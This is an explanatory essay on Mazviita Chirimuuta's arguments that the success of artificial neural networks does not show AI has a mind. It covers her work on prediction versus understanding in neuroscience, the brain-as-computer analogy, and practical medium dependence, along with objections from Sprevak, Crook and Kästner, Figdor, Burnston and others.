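# Mazviita Chirimuuta on why the success of neural networks does not show that AI has a mind

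## From modelling visual neurons to doubts about deep learning, to 2020

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience at the University of Edinburgh, argues that the success of artificial neural networks is not evidence that AI has a mind. She has a first degree in philosophy and psychology and a doctorate in vision science from Cambridge, and moved into philosophy in 2005. Her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) won the Lakatos Award for philosophy of science.

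An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength, or weight, of the connection that carried it. It then adds up the products, passes the total through a simple fixed function and sends on the result. Engineers choose the layout of the units, and training sets the weights. To train a network to recognise objects, for instance, engineers feed it a labelled picture, compare its output with the label, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this with a million or more pictures. A network with many layers of units is "deep". Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are very large deep networks trained on text.

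The units are named after nerve cells but resemble them only slightly. Each unit performs a short calculation. A living neuron sends out electrical pulses, or spikes, and has branches that process signals themselves. It constantly uses energy to stay alive, and other cells and hormones around it alter its behaviour. According to R&D World, designers did borrow one large feature of the brain, building vision networks in layers because visual information in the brain passes through a series of areas and becomes more specific at each.

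From this history many people draw a conclusion about minds, in four steps:

1. Engineers modelled neural networks, loosely, on brains.
2. The networks now match people at many tasks, and they predict how real neurons respond.
3. So the networks share with brains whatever it is about brains that produces intelligence.
4. So the networks are mind-like.

Step 2 has had good support for over a decade. In 2014, MIT News' *In one aspect of vision, computers catch up to primate brain* reported that the newest networks matched the primate brain at identifying objects. Chirimuuta accepts that the networks perform this well but objects to what people infer from it. Her objection grew out of her own attempts to predict what single neurons do.

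### The linear hypothesis

In the 1970s, her doctoral supervisor, David Tolhurst, had recorded from cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. He wanted to establish that these cells act as linear filters. A V1 cell responds to light in one small region of the visual field, its receptive field. Light excites the cell in some parts of that region and inhibits it in others. If the cell is linear, its response to two stimuli together equals the sum of its responses to each alone.

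Take some invented numbers. Bar A raises a cell's firing by 10 spikes a second and bar B raises it by 6. A linear cell that receives both bars fires 16 spikes a second faster, and if bar A doubles in strength its share rises from 10 to 20. A bar C in an inhibitory zone, which lowers firing by 4, brings the total for A, B and C down to 12. The whole cell then fits into one short equation,

response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …,

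where each x is the light at one point and each w is the weight the cell gives it. Modellers add a last step that converts the sum into a firing rate, since a rate cannot fall below zero.

The equation is attractive because an experimenter can measure the weights with dots and bars, then use it to predict the cell's response to any picture. It also describes what the cell does, such as picking out a stripe of a certain width and tilt. In *Apocalyptic Technology*, a lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy's 2025–26 series, Chirimuuta recalls that the hypothesis gave the laboratory hope that one simple principle might underlie the apparent complexity of the whole brain.

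By the 1990s the data no longer fitted the model, because the activity of one V1 neuron turned out to depend on the activity of others far more than anyone had expected. In the invented example, a pattern D that has no effect on the cell by itself might cut the response to bar A from 10 to 6, whereas adding the separate responses would give 10. David Heeger's 1992 normalization model partly solved this problem by dividing each cell's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours.

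Chirimuuta worked with repaired models of this sort in the early 2000s. She measured how well people could tell two levels of contrast apart and checked whether simulated V1 cells predicted the results. In an interview on the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2020), she says that the models did well with small striped patches on a grey screen. Her harder task was to test whether they still worked on natural images. The group had some success and published three articles, but Tolhurst was never quite happy with the models and kept adjusting them. Even then, she was puzzled that anything so simple could capture a piece of the brain. She later came to think that the experimenters had created the simplicity themselves, because a simple equation will predict what a cell does when it is shown almost nothing except one striped patch.

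### Prediction without a hypothesis

When she returned to the subject about 15 years later, many laboratories had switched to deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, layer by layer. The modeller gives such a network pictures paired with recorded responses, and training finds weights that reproduce the link between them, so nobody has to propose what the cell computes.

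Chirimuuta (2020) reviews the results in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*. McIntosh and colleagues (2016) trained a network on the responses of cells in the retina to 25 minutes of moving images, either natural scenes or "white noise" like the snow on an untuned television. The network trained on noise alone predicted responses to natural scenes fairly well, which the older models had failed to do. Cadena and colleagues (2019) beat the best of the earlier models of V1. Chirimuuta wrote to Tolhurst about the new methods and reports that he agreed they worked, "but it means giving up on science".

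In her 2020 paper, published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, she turns that reaction into an argument. She argues that the more accurately a model of what neurons compute predicts, the less it helps a scientist to understand. She takes her account of understanding from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who got it from the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman. On this account, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise, in qualitative terms, what follows from it without doing the exact calculation.

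Her clearest case is motor cortex decoders, programs that turn recorded brain activity into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. The population vector algorithm of 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and that its firing falls off with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended movement. The decoder adds up the preferred directions, each weighted by how strongly its neuron is firing. If the "down" neuron fires strongly and the "left" neuron moderately, anyone can see that the arm will go down and a little to the left. Later decoders kept the linear rule and smoothed out noise with a running estimate of the movement's path. Then Sussillo and colleagues (2012) trained a recurrent network, one with feedback loops, which got users to their targets faster. No one can predict from the recorded firing, even roughly, which movement that network will produce.

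The simple models have several advantages here. Researchers can draw them as wiring diagrams, state their assumptions, rely on output rising in proportion to input, and write down the function from stimulus to response. They can then ask why a cell should compute that function rather than another, and answer, for V1, that it is an efficient way to process visual information. A trained network also contains a function, but it is spread across the weights, in a form that nobody can compare with a theory of neural coding.

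Chirimuuta argues that the trade-off would remain even if researchers fully succeeded in reading the weights. The recovered equation would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the older equations, so "eyeballing" it would give no feel for how changing one term alters the result.

A second objection is that the simple models are false, so it is unclear how they can give understanding. The population vector algorithm, for example, assumes that preferred directions are spread evenly across the motor cortex, and they are not. Chirimuuta responds that a model need not be true to give understanding. On this "non-factive" view, which she shares with de Regt and others, understanding is a compromise between the complexity of nature and the limits of human minds. Abstraction (leaving details out) and idealization (putting in features known to be false) make the compromise possible, whereas a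 perfect copy of the brain would be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

The argument rests on two case histories and a criterion. Nobody has measured how much scientists understand before and after they adopt a network. The paper's scope is also narrower than its title suggests. It covers networks used as all-purpose curve-fitters for the responses of neurons, but not networks whose layers are meant to represent areas of the brain. Chirimuuta also doesn't think the trade-off holds everywhere in science. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* gives a good example of an exception, the equations Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used to describe the nerve impulse with four variables. The same article describes a network that learned to predict simulated planetary orbits without learning the laws behind them. Chirimuuta expects this pattern wherever there are many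 nonlinear dependencies and scientists need accuracy outside the laboratory.

### Control as a kind of understanding

Some neuroscientists would rather change what "understanding" means. The best evidence for their view is a 2019 study by Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo at MIT, described in MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*. The researchers studied V4, an area midway along the brain's pathway for recognising objects. They showed the same images to animals and to a network trained on object recognition, and used the responses to match neurons with units in the network, five to 40 neurons at a time. Then they had the network generate images that should make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible.

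The images look like nothing in nature, but on average they made the target neurons about 40 percent more active than natural images did. In a harder test, the team tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet, and succeeded with little spillover for most of the neurons they tested. DiCarlo said the model is useful "whether you understand how the model works or not". In a commentary on the study, Aaron Batista and Konrad Kording went further and suggested that being able to control a system might be one way of understanding it, and perhaps the more effective way for something as complex as a brain.

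On Brain Inspired, Chirimuuta called the study impressive but said the proposal redefined understanding. For her, understanding means finding a simpler order beneath a mass of complicated appearances, and a recipe for exciting neurons does not supply one. She seems right that finding such an order is a different achievement from controlling neurons. A driver who can steer but cannot explain why the engine stalls lacks something that a mechanic has, whatever we call it.

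The network in the study predicted responses with nearly 90 percent accuracy for natural images and about 54 percent for the synthetic ones. This is a problem for step 3 of the inference, because a network that had captured what V4 neurons do should not lose so much accuracy on unusual pictures. It is also a smaller problem for Chirimuuta. Her paper assumes that a model which predicts better does so because it comes closer to the neuron's real computation, but this model predicted much better for familiar kinds of image than for unfamiliar ones.

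### Is there a trade-off at all?

In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Barnaby Crook and Lena Kästner, philosophers at the University of Bayreuth, say they think the worry is a mistake. They accept that accurate models are often harder to understand. But they argue that scientists want to understand the brain, and that a model that is hard to grasp may still teach them more about it than an easy one. For Crook and Kästner, understanding a phenomenon includes being able to roughly predict it, answer many questions about it and intervene on it.

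Crook and Kästner illustrate this with a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model has two terms. He adds them in his head without error, but his predictions are poor. Alice's model has five terms. She always forgets the fifth, so she works out 0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄, and she sometimes muddles the multipliers, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. They conclude that Alice, who partly grasps a better model, understands the system better.

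The example doesn't prove as much as their argument needs. They measure understanding by prediction alone, and Chirimuuta rejects equating the two. Alice's model is also a short weighted sum with visible coefficients, so by Chirimuuta's standard it is highly intelligible, unlike a network with millions of weights.

Their cases from real research are stronger. Kozachkov and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory over a delay, some with a mechanism for short-term changes in connection strength and some without. Both kinds coped with distraction, but those with the mechanism held up better when connections were lost, and their activity looked more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers got this evidence about how memory might work by comparing designs, without having to extract an equation from the weights.

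Crook and Kästner also propose a method for interpreting networks. Researchers would train a network on a task that animals face, compare its behaviour with the animals', work out its internal structure, turn the findings into hypotheses about the brain, and test those on living tissue. Crook and Kästner admit that working out the structure is the most uncertain step. As proof that it can be done, they cite a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found that more than 50,000 parameters for detecting curves amounted to an algorithm they could describe in a few sentences. Cammarata and colleagues then rebuilt that part of the network by hand. In *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, Willeke and colleagues used networks as "digital twins" of V4 neurons to find the images that excite each neuron most.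 Crook and Kästner point out that the results resembled the preferences of single units in InceptionV1.

The curve detectors are a counterexample to Chirimuuta's assumption that whatever came out of a network would be too complicated to take in at a glance. It is unclear how far this generalises, since curve detection is one small part of a network that nobody built as a model of the brain. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, adds a reason for patience, which is that what scientists find intelligible changes as their tools improve, and a fixed preference for simple theories could lead them away from a complicated truth.

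So the trade-off holds, at least for now, for individual models of what a neuron computes. That does not mean neuroscientists as a whole understand less because they use networks. They still have the old models, and Chirimuuta accepts that an inquisitive scientist can get hypotheses from networks.

Whether a network has a mind is a separate question, which the 2020 paper leaves open. A system can be opaque to the people who study it and still have a mind, as human beings do. The paper even leaves some room to defend step 3, because in it Chirimuuta assumes that neurons compute functions and that a good network comes close to computing the same ones. She said on Brain Inspired in June 2020 that her work on prediction and understanding assumed the computational view of the brain. In the same conversation, she doubted that anything without living cells could reproduce the brain's adaptive intelligence.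 To defend that doubt, she had to question the computational view and ask whether the brain is a computer or only resembles one in ways that scientists find useful.

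## The argument that the brain is only like a computer, 2021 to 2024

In 2018 Chirimuuta took a sabbatical to write a book extending her papers on computational explanation. She recalls in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) that she spent it reading early twentieth-century neurology and philosophy of science, and that this reading reversed her views on what computational models mean.

In *Your Brain Is Like a Computer*, a 2021 book chapter, Chirimuuta proposes that the brain is like a computer in some respects, and that which respects stand out depends partly on scientists' goals and techniques. She calls this the analogical interpretation. It differs from the two answers people usually expect when they ask whether the brain is a computer, which are that it literally is one or that the phrase is a metaphor and strictly false. The opposing view is the literal interpretation, which she describes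 in *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models* as the dominant view in neuroscience. It holds that if a mature computational model predicts brain data well, there are grounds for saying that the brain performs the model's computations.

To infer from the success of neural networks that AI has a mind, one must assume something close to the literal interpretation, that the brain is a computer. If networks and brains are alike only in ways that suited the modeller, a network's success is much weaker evidence that it has a mind.

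### Three ways to simplify a brain

A human brain contains about 85 billion neurons and roughly as many other cells, called glia. Each neuron in the cortex connects with around 10,000 others. No two neurons are identical, and experience keeps changing them, so a brain is never in the same state twice. When experimenters show an animal the same picture repeatedly, its neurons respond a little differently each time, and the experimenters normally treat the differences as noise and average them out.

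Any usable theory of the brain has to leave out most of its detail. Chirimuuta finds that neuroscientists do this by describing the brain in mathematics, studying parts of it under simple conditions, and comparing it with a machine they already understand. She calls these strategies mathematization, reduction and analogy.

Mathematization keeps a few measurable quantities and the relations between them. It always involves abstraction and usually idealization. A model that treats a neuron as a single point is an abstraction, because it leaves out the cell's branches. A model in which all neurons update in time with a shared clock is an idealization, because real neurons have no such clock. Chirimuuta argues that even the most detailed mathematical model is abstract. She borrows an example from the philosopher Henri Bergson, in which counting the fifty sheep in a flock requires disregarding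 the differences that let the shepherd tell them apart.

Reduction is harder in neuroscience than in physics. A physicist can expect an isolated particle to behave the same way elsewhere, but neurons adjust to whatever stimuli they receive. Experiments with striped patches may therefore have made V1 cells behave more simply than they otherwise would.

### The reflex theory

Chirimuuta's cautionary example is the reflex theory, which dominated neuroscience in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. When a doctor taps below a patient's kneecap, the tap stretches a muscle, a sensory nerve carries a signal to the spinal cord, a motor nerve carries one back, and the leg kicks. Reflex theorists held that the brain works entirely through reflex arcs like this one, combined and modified by learning. On their view, getting up to answer the doorbell differs from a knee jerk mainly in the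 number of arcs involved.

Able scientists had good reasons to believe this. The spinal arcs were real, and experimenters could isolate and measure them. In her summary of the book, Chirimuuta adds that the theory resembled the method that had worked so well in classical physics, where researchers explained complicated motions by breaking them into simple ones.

Reflexes did not behave in the whole animal as they did in isolation. Even the knee jerk gets stronger if the patient clenches their hands. Charles Sherrington, the leading researcher on spinal reflexes, wrote in 1906 that the simple reflex was probably a pure abstraction, because no part of the nervous system acts without affecting other parts. Other critics objected that no collection of fixed reactions could account for how a whole animal acts. In the abstract of *Reflex theory, cautionary tale* (2021), available on PhilPeople,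 Chirimuuta concludes that the theory did not live up to its own theoretical and empirical ambitions. By the middle of the twentieth century, the computational theory had replaced it.

She infers that a simplification can rest on sound experiments and guide a field for decades without truly describing what the brain is, and that the computational theory may be another example. This is a fair warning, but one failed theory is weak evidence about its successor, especially since computational models have produced machines that recognise objects and reflex theory did not. Reflex theory also did not simply fail and get replaced. Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, a review of the book, points out that the idea of a reflex passed through research on conditioning into modern reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward.

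### From neuron to logic gate and back

In the 1930s Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist who had moved into biology, tried to write equations for the nerve impulse directly. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts instead combined mathematics with an analogy to computing.

A McCulloch-Pitts neuron is either on or off. At each tick of a clock it counts the active inputs that excite it and fires if the count reaches a threshold, θ. A single active inhibitory input keeps it silent:

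output = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ θ and no inhibitory input is active; otherwise output = 0.

A unit with two exciting inputs and a threshold θ of 2 fires only when both inputs are on, which is the logical operation AND. If θ is 1, it fires when at least one is on, which is OR. A unit with a threshold of 0 and one inhibitory input fires unless that input is on, which is NOT. Engineers can build any logical circuit from these three operations, so a large enough network of such neurons can compute whatever a logical circuit can.

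The model omits nearly everything else about the cell. A cortical neuron's input branches produce spikes of their own, and modellers have represented these branches as miniature neural networks. A single synapse, the junction between two neurons, contains 2,000 to 3,000 kinds of protein. Glia also signal to neurons and to one another. For Chirimuuta, the great benefit of the computer analogy is that it gives neuroscientists a reason to set all this aside. They can treat whatever corresponds to something in the machine as information processing and the rest as support that keeps the cell alive.

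McCulloch and Pitts described neurons as logical units and left out the rest of the cell. Engineers later gave these units adjustable connections and developed them into today's neural networks. Neuroscientists adopted the trained networks as models of the brain, and some commentators now take the resemblance as a sign that the networks are mind-like. But part of the resemblance comes from McCulloch and Pitts's original simplification, so it cannot show that the parts of the cell they ignored are unimportant.

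The charge of circularity has limits, however. Engineers chose the units but not what they would come to detect, and some units in trained image networks respond to the same kinds of pattern as cells in the visual cortex.

### Haptic realism

Chirimuuta resists the literal interpretation because of a general view of science. In *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, Chirimuuta argues that no science of a complex system describes things as they are, independently of us, as traditional scientific realists believe the best theories do. The book instead proposes "haptic realism", named after the Greek-derived word for touch. Scientific models are like hands, which we use both to feel things and to move them. Someone testing whether a peach is ripe handles it differently from someone picking it. Similarly, researchers who hope to treat memory loss and researchers who want to build artificial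 agents will produce different models of the same brain region, and each model can be good for its purpose.

On this view, scientists can't make up whatever they like, since most models fail when people try to use them. But a model that works achieves a fit between the brain, the limits of human understanding and a practical goal. Realists often argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. Chirimuuta replies that practical success, like understanding, often depends on a model's distortions.

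In his work on vision, for example, David Marr modelled certain cells in the retina with a formula called the Laplacian of Gaussian, which blurs an image slightly and picks out the places where brightness changes sharply. He concluded that the cells themselves compute this formula and so help the brain to find edges. A haptic realist can accept that the formula predicts the cells' responses and helps to explain how animals see edges, without accepting that the cells compute it.

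Philosophers raised two objections to haptic realism in a 2026 symposium on the book in the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*. According to Haueis, in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, Zoe Drayson argued that the hands-on way scientists acquire knowledge does not settle whether that knowledge is true of a mind-independent world. Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues noted that the view relies on scientists causally interacting with brains, and asked whether that interaction is itself independent of our minds. Drayson's objection is more damaging here, because a formula chosen for convenience might still be the one the cells compute.

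### The pocket calculator

In *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, Mark Sprevak, a philosopher at Edinburgh, argues that idealization is no evidence against literal computation. He gives the example of a pocket calculator. We say that it computes addition, but this is an idealization, because addition applies to every pair of numbers and the calculator can handle only those that fit its display. Programmers also idealize when they describe a computer as running the steps they wrote, because a program called a compiler has reordered and rewritten those steps almost beyond recognition. Nobody takes these idealizations to show that calculators and computers are only like computers.

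Chirimuuta agreed that idealization alone does not show that a system isn't computing, but replied that her case depends on a difference between calculators and brains. We know that calculators compute because people built them so that their physical states would correspond to arithmetic. We can't say the same of brains unless we assume that evolution works like a computer engineer. Engineers also design digital machines so that the software can be understood apart from the hardware, whereas in living things what a part does usually depends closely on its structure. A protein's function, for example, depends on how it folds.

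Sprevak suggested in response that organisms must solve definite computational problems to survive, and that natural selection could tune a brain to solve them without an engineer. This seems reasonable, so the absence of a designer cannot settle whether the brain is a computer or only like one. Chirimuuta's argument therefore depends mainly on her claim that structure and function are inseparable in the brain.

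She also limited her argument to digital computers and allowed that analogue machines, whose function is tied more closely to their physical structure, might be much more like brains. Burnston thinks the book should have taken analogue computation seriously, because neuroscientists now routinely describe the changing activity of populations of neurons as computation. If the brain is an analogue computer, the literal interpretation could be true in general but still give little support to the idea that a digital network shares the brain's abilities.

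### How closely networks match the visual system

The literal interpretation would gain support if networks processed images the way the brain does. Networks do well on the usual test of this, which resembles the one in the MIT experiments on area V4. Researchers fit a weighted mixture of network units to each neuron, then check whether the mixture predicts the neuron's response to new images.

A good score on this test does not show that the network and the cortex go through the same steps, and more direct comparisons have given mixed results. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, by Colaço, Poldrack, Burnston, the philosopher Carl Craver and colleagues, describes a study by Sexton and Love (2022). If layers of the network correspond to successive areas of the brain, activity from an early visual area should fit an early layer. Sexton and Love mapped recorded brain activity onto different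 layers of a network and tested how well the network then categorised objects. Even activity from early areas reproduced the network's performance only when mapped to a late layer.

Networks also make different mistakes from people. They often classify objects by texture where people use shape, so a network may label a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues (2023) collected many such failures and argued that a network can predict brain responses well while having little in common with human vision. Other researchers have had to add feedback connections to networks to reproduce how neural responses change over time.

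Colaço and colleagues argue, without running a new comparison, that asking whether deep networks explain vision is too general, because every model is abstract and idealized. They say a critic should ask which features a modeller attributes to the brain, and whether the model gets those features right. For instance, the texture results are evidence against networks as models of how people categorise objects, but the same networks might still explain something about how single neurons respond.

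This standard is better than a general complaint about simplification, but the inference from networks to minds is still hard to defend under it. The claim that networks share "whatever produces intelligence" with brains does not name a feature that anyone could check. Where researchers have named one, such as the correspondence between network layers and brain areas, the match is often much looser than predicted.

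### Does simplification rule out explanation?

In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, Figdor defends simplified models by comparing them to a tourist map, which leaves out most of a town but still shows the landmarks in the right places. Figdor therefore asks why cognition should be "very different" from what neural networks suggest.

Chirimuuta answered that networks omit features already known to matter for cognition. Their units have no anatomy, although a neuron's structure affects what it does, and learning in the brain involves many processes besides strengthening and weakening connections. This is a good reply about current networks, and Figdor, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, did not doubt that they are deficient. But she disputed the book's much stronger claim that the laws of nature rule out general intelligence with consciousness in a standard digital computer.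 Engineers might be able to add whatever current networks lack.

Chirimuuta argues that a digital model can reproduce very few of a living system's structural properties, so if function depends on structure, some functions will be missing too. The argument also needs the premise that consciousness or understanding is among the missing functions. Figdor asked which biological features matter for these and why, and Chirimuuta admitted that her training in visual neuroscience had not prepared her to say much about where to begin looking. She compared computational researchers to someone who searches for lost keys only under the streetlight. The comparison is a good reason to look beyond computation, but it doesn't show which biological features matter.

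Burnston, who calls the book a landmark, finds a related inconsistency. Chirimuuta holds that every description of the brain comes from some simplifying framework and that none shows the brain as it is in itself. Yet she also states without qualification that the brain could not be a computer and that computers could not be conscious. Burnston argues that by her own account she could say this only from within another framework, which would have no better claim to the truth. He thinks she should say only that it would be a mistake to identify consciousness with computation.

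### Losing a reason to believe in AI minds

Chirimuuta's argument about idealization weakens the case for AI minds that rests on a resemblance between networks and brains, but by itself it leaves open whether AI has a mind. Similarly, if a jury learns that a witness who placed a suspect in London was guessing, it loses its reason to think the suspect was there, but it does not learn that he was somewhere else.

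Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. Let M be the claim that a certain AI system has a mind and E the evidence that its networks resemble brains. Then

odds of M given E = (probability of E if M is true ÷ probability of E if M is false) × odds of M before E.

A reader might start with 10 percent confidence that the system has a mind (M), or odds of 1 to 9, and think the resemblance is four times as likely if M is true. Their odds would then rise to 4 to 9, about 31 percent. If Chirimuuta persuades them that modellers would have found the same resemblance whether or not M is true, the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and their confidence returns to 10 percent. To go lower, they would need evidence that is more likely if the system has no mind.

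Differences between brains and networks could be evidence of that kind, but only if minds need the features that networks lack. A system might have a mind without working like a brain. In *The Details Might Just Matter*, Chirimuuta tries to solve this problem by appealing to Alfred North Whitehead's fallacy of misplaced concreteness, the error of mistaking an abstraction for the concrete thing it came from. She argues that computational explanations draw only on what brains and computers have in common. Since animals are conscious and computers are not, she reasons, we should look for the explanation of consciousness in features that only animals have. This is a sensible suggestion about where to do research, but it would be circular as an argument that AI lacks consciousness, because it assumes that computers are not conscious.

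In that essay she writes only that living, metabolising cells "could well be crucial" to consciousness, which is more cautious than her claim of impossibility. To conclude from this that AI has no mind, she needs to explain what living material contributes. In the 2026 symposium, Zed Adams and Jake Browning found two possible explanations in her book: biological processes may be too intricately entangled for a digital machine to emulate, or brains may owe their abilities to an energy efficiency that computers cannot approach. They asked which she relies on, and whether she can hold both.

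## The argument from energy and living material, 2022 to 2026

In papers from 2024 and 2026, Chirimuuta combines the two explanations. She argues that brains run on little energy because they use nearly every feature of living cells for signalling, and that a digital machine could reproduce this only with enormous resources. She opposes the view that what a mind is made of makes no difference to what it can do.

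### Medium independence

A process has medium independence if any material with enough distinguishable states can carry it out. The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term in 1985 for formal systems, which consist of symbols and rules for manipulating them. Morse code, for example, needs only a difference between short and long, so people can send it with flashes of light, bursts of sound or marks in a notebook. A digital computer needs only a difference between two ranges of voltage, which stand for 0 and 1. Mousetraps come in many designs but are not medium independent, because they must be solid enough to hold a mouse.

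Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computing, holds that the brain computes and that its computations are medium independent. In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), he and Neal Anderson cite the success of neural networks in support. If artificial networks can run the same or similar computations as the brain, those computations do not need neurons. Step 3 of the inference from networks to minds relies on a similar assumption, because it attributes intelligence in silicon and in brain tissue to the same source.

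In a 2022 comment on an earlier book of Piccinini's, Chirimuuta argued that most signalling in the brain depends on its medium. Her reason was that when a spike reaches the end of a neuron, it usually triggers the release of molecules, and their effect on the next cell depends on their shape and on the proteins they bind to. The opposite view is plausible for the spikes themselves, since many materials can carry a voltage.

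Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the brain evolved in such a way that its signalling and metabolism cannot be separated. ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, also carries signals from neurons and glia. This is a problem for a famous thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs, while the patient goes on talking. Each chip would have to detect and release many different molecules, respond to gases such as nitric oxide that spread through the tissue, and alter itself with experience. Cao concludes that far fewer materials could do a neuron's job than philosophers have assumed. However, Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, and counts some neural-network models as relatively successful.

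Zoe Drayson replied in 2025 that such facts do not undermine medium independence. Drayson accepts that the properties of neural tissue affect how a brain carries out a computation, just as the properties of silicon affect how a laptop does. But Drayson argues that to compute is to implement a formal system, which is the same whatever implements it.

In her 2026 paper *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta asks why anyone should think that the brain implements a formal system. As in her reply to Sprevak, she points out that evolution, unlike a computer engineer, had no such system to work from. She also argues that leaving out details to make a model is not the same as finding a formal system in the brain. Meteorologists leave out details when they model storms, but nobody concludes from this that storms execute their equations.

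Her second reply does not depend on whether the brain implements a formal system. Even if it does, perhaps no other material could run that system in practice, because it would take, in her example, a data centre the size of Asia.

### Practical medium dependence

Philosophers of mind have mostly asked what is possible in principle. Chirimuuta contrasts two branches of mathematics. Computability theory asks whether an algorithm would ever finish, while complexity theory asks how much time and memory it would need. An algorithm that takes longer than the age of the universe is no use to anyone. She wants to ask the practical question about brains, and defines a term for it. A system is practically medium independent if some formal description of it meets two conditions:

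1. Engineers could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material.
2. The description is rich enough to account for all the functional capacities that researchers have observed in the system.

If no description meets both conditions, the system is practically medium dependent. Living cells and silicon count as fundamentally different materials. "Feasibly" means with resources that people could reasonably expect to have, without unrealistic new technology. Existing digital computers and most analogue ones are practically medium independent. For instance, an analogue machine that computes integrals with a metal disc would work as well with a rigid plastic one. Quantum computers probably won't qualify, because no classical machine could match their speed.

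Neural-network models of brain areas meet the first condition, since they run on ordinary chips, but they fail the second. They roughly reproduce the brain's electrical signals and leave out its chemistry. In a real brain, changes in the connections between neurons depend on chemical processes, and networks without those processes learn at very different rates from animals. A model that included the relevant molecules might meet the second condition, but it would fail the first because, as Cao points out, simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing.

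The second condition is so strict that a network reproducing nineteen out of twenty human abilities would fail it. It is a reasonable test of whether two systems are equivalent, but a poor test of whether something has a mind, because people who lose their sight or long-term memory still have minds.

### The resource argument

Chirimuuta still has to show that the fine detail matters to what the brain can do, and she argues for this from evolution. Her simplest illustration uses a forearm as a signalling device. If an observer can reliably tell N positions apart, one arm carries

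information = log₂ N bits.

Two positions, up and down, carry 1 bit. Sixteen distinguishable angles carry 4 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. Noise limits how many angles an observer can distinguish. Sixteen positions spread over a half circle are 12 degrees apart, so the observer can misjudge the angle by almost 6 degrees and still read the message correctly. If errors reach 20 degrees, neighbouring positions must be more than 40 degrees apart, so only five fit, carrying about 2.3 bits. The two-position code survives errors of almost 90 degrees, and digital engineers accept fewer bits per signal to get this reliability.

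The forearm example shows why it is efficient to use more of an object's properties, but not why the resulting code would be hard to move to another object, since sixteen angles of an arm translate easily into sixteen positions of a dial. Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, a commentary on Anderson and Piccinini's book, gives a better example, in which people send messages using the positions of sheep on a hillside. They could confine the sheep to paths between electric fences. Anything able to move along the paths could then replace the sheep, but the fences take material and power. Or they could let the sheep roam and slowly work out a convention that fits the way the sheep move. This uses fewer resources and conveys more, but the messages now depend on the terrain, the weather and how hungry the sheep are, so replacing the sheep with goats would change the messages.

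Chirimuuta argues that evolution put the properties of living material to use instead of suppressing them. Neurons take a lot of resources to build and maintain, so evolution favoured signalling that needs few, and the most economical way to signal is to adapt reactions that cells already carry out. She cites Sterling and Laughlin (2015), who argue that most signalling in the brain uses local chemistry, which takes little energy, and that neurons need energy-intensive spikes only for messages that must travel far or arrive at a precise time. A medium-independent brain would leave most of its material's properties unused and would need extra resources to stop them from interfering, as computers need cooling fans. She thinks a brain this wasteful could not have evolved, though she doesn't claim that brains are perfectly efficient.

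She concludes that the brain is practically medium dependent, and that human-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) on digital hardware is therefore not feasible. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of neurons, have so far mostly reduced the brain to spikes as well. The only feasible route she sees is synthetic biology, which she calls unrealistic for now.

### Seventeen watts and two megawatts

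For the energy gap, Chirimuuta quotes Jamadar and colleagues (2025), who put the power of a brain at about 17 watts and that of a large computing cluster at about 2 megawatts. The ratio is

2,000,000 ÷ 17 ≈ 118,000,

or five orders of magnitude, although the passage she quotes gives "up to six". Some sites now use far more than that cluster. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, which would power nearly 59 million brains.

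These figures compare how fast brains and machines use energy, not how much they get done with it. A cluster that did the work of 118,000 people in the same time would use no more energy than their brains. The 17-watt figure also excludes the rest of the body, which keeps the brain alive. The brain accounts for about a fifth of the body's resting energy use, so a whole person at rest needs about 85 watts.

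The feasibility of a machine that does everything a brain does depends most on how much power it would need, which nobody has measured. Chirimuuta acknowledges that this work remains to be done and, at the end of the paper, suggests estimating the energy needed to simulate both the chemical and the electrical signalling in a single neural circuit. The result would indicate whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something closer to a physical impossibility.

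### Thrift and waste

Without that estimate the argument has a gap, because engineers do not face the same resource limits as evolution. Someone who wants 4 bits from two-position arms can use four arms, which takes four times as much equipment but works. To rule out such inefficient designs, Chirimuuta needs to show that they would waste an enormous amount of resources. Her evidence for this is how many resources it takes to simulate molecules, and the efficiency of evolved organisms does not strengthen that evidence.

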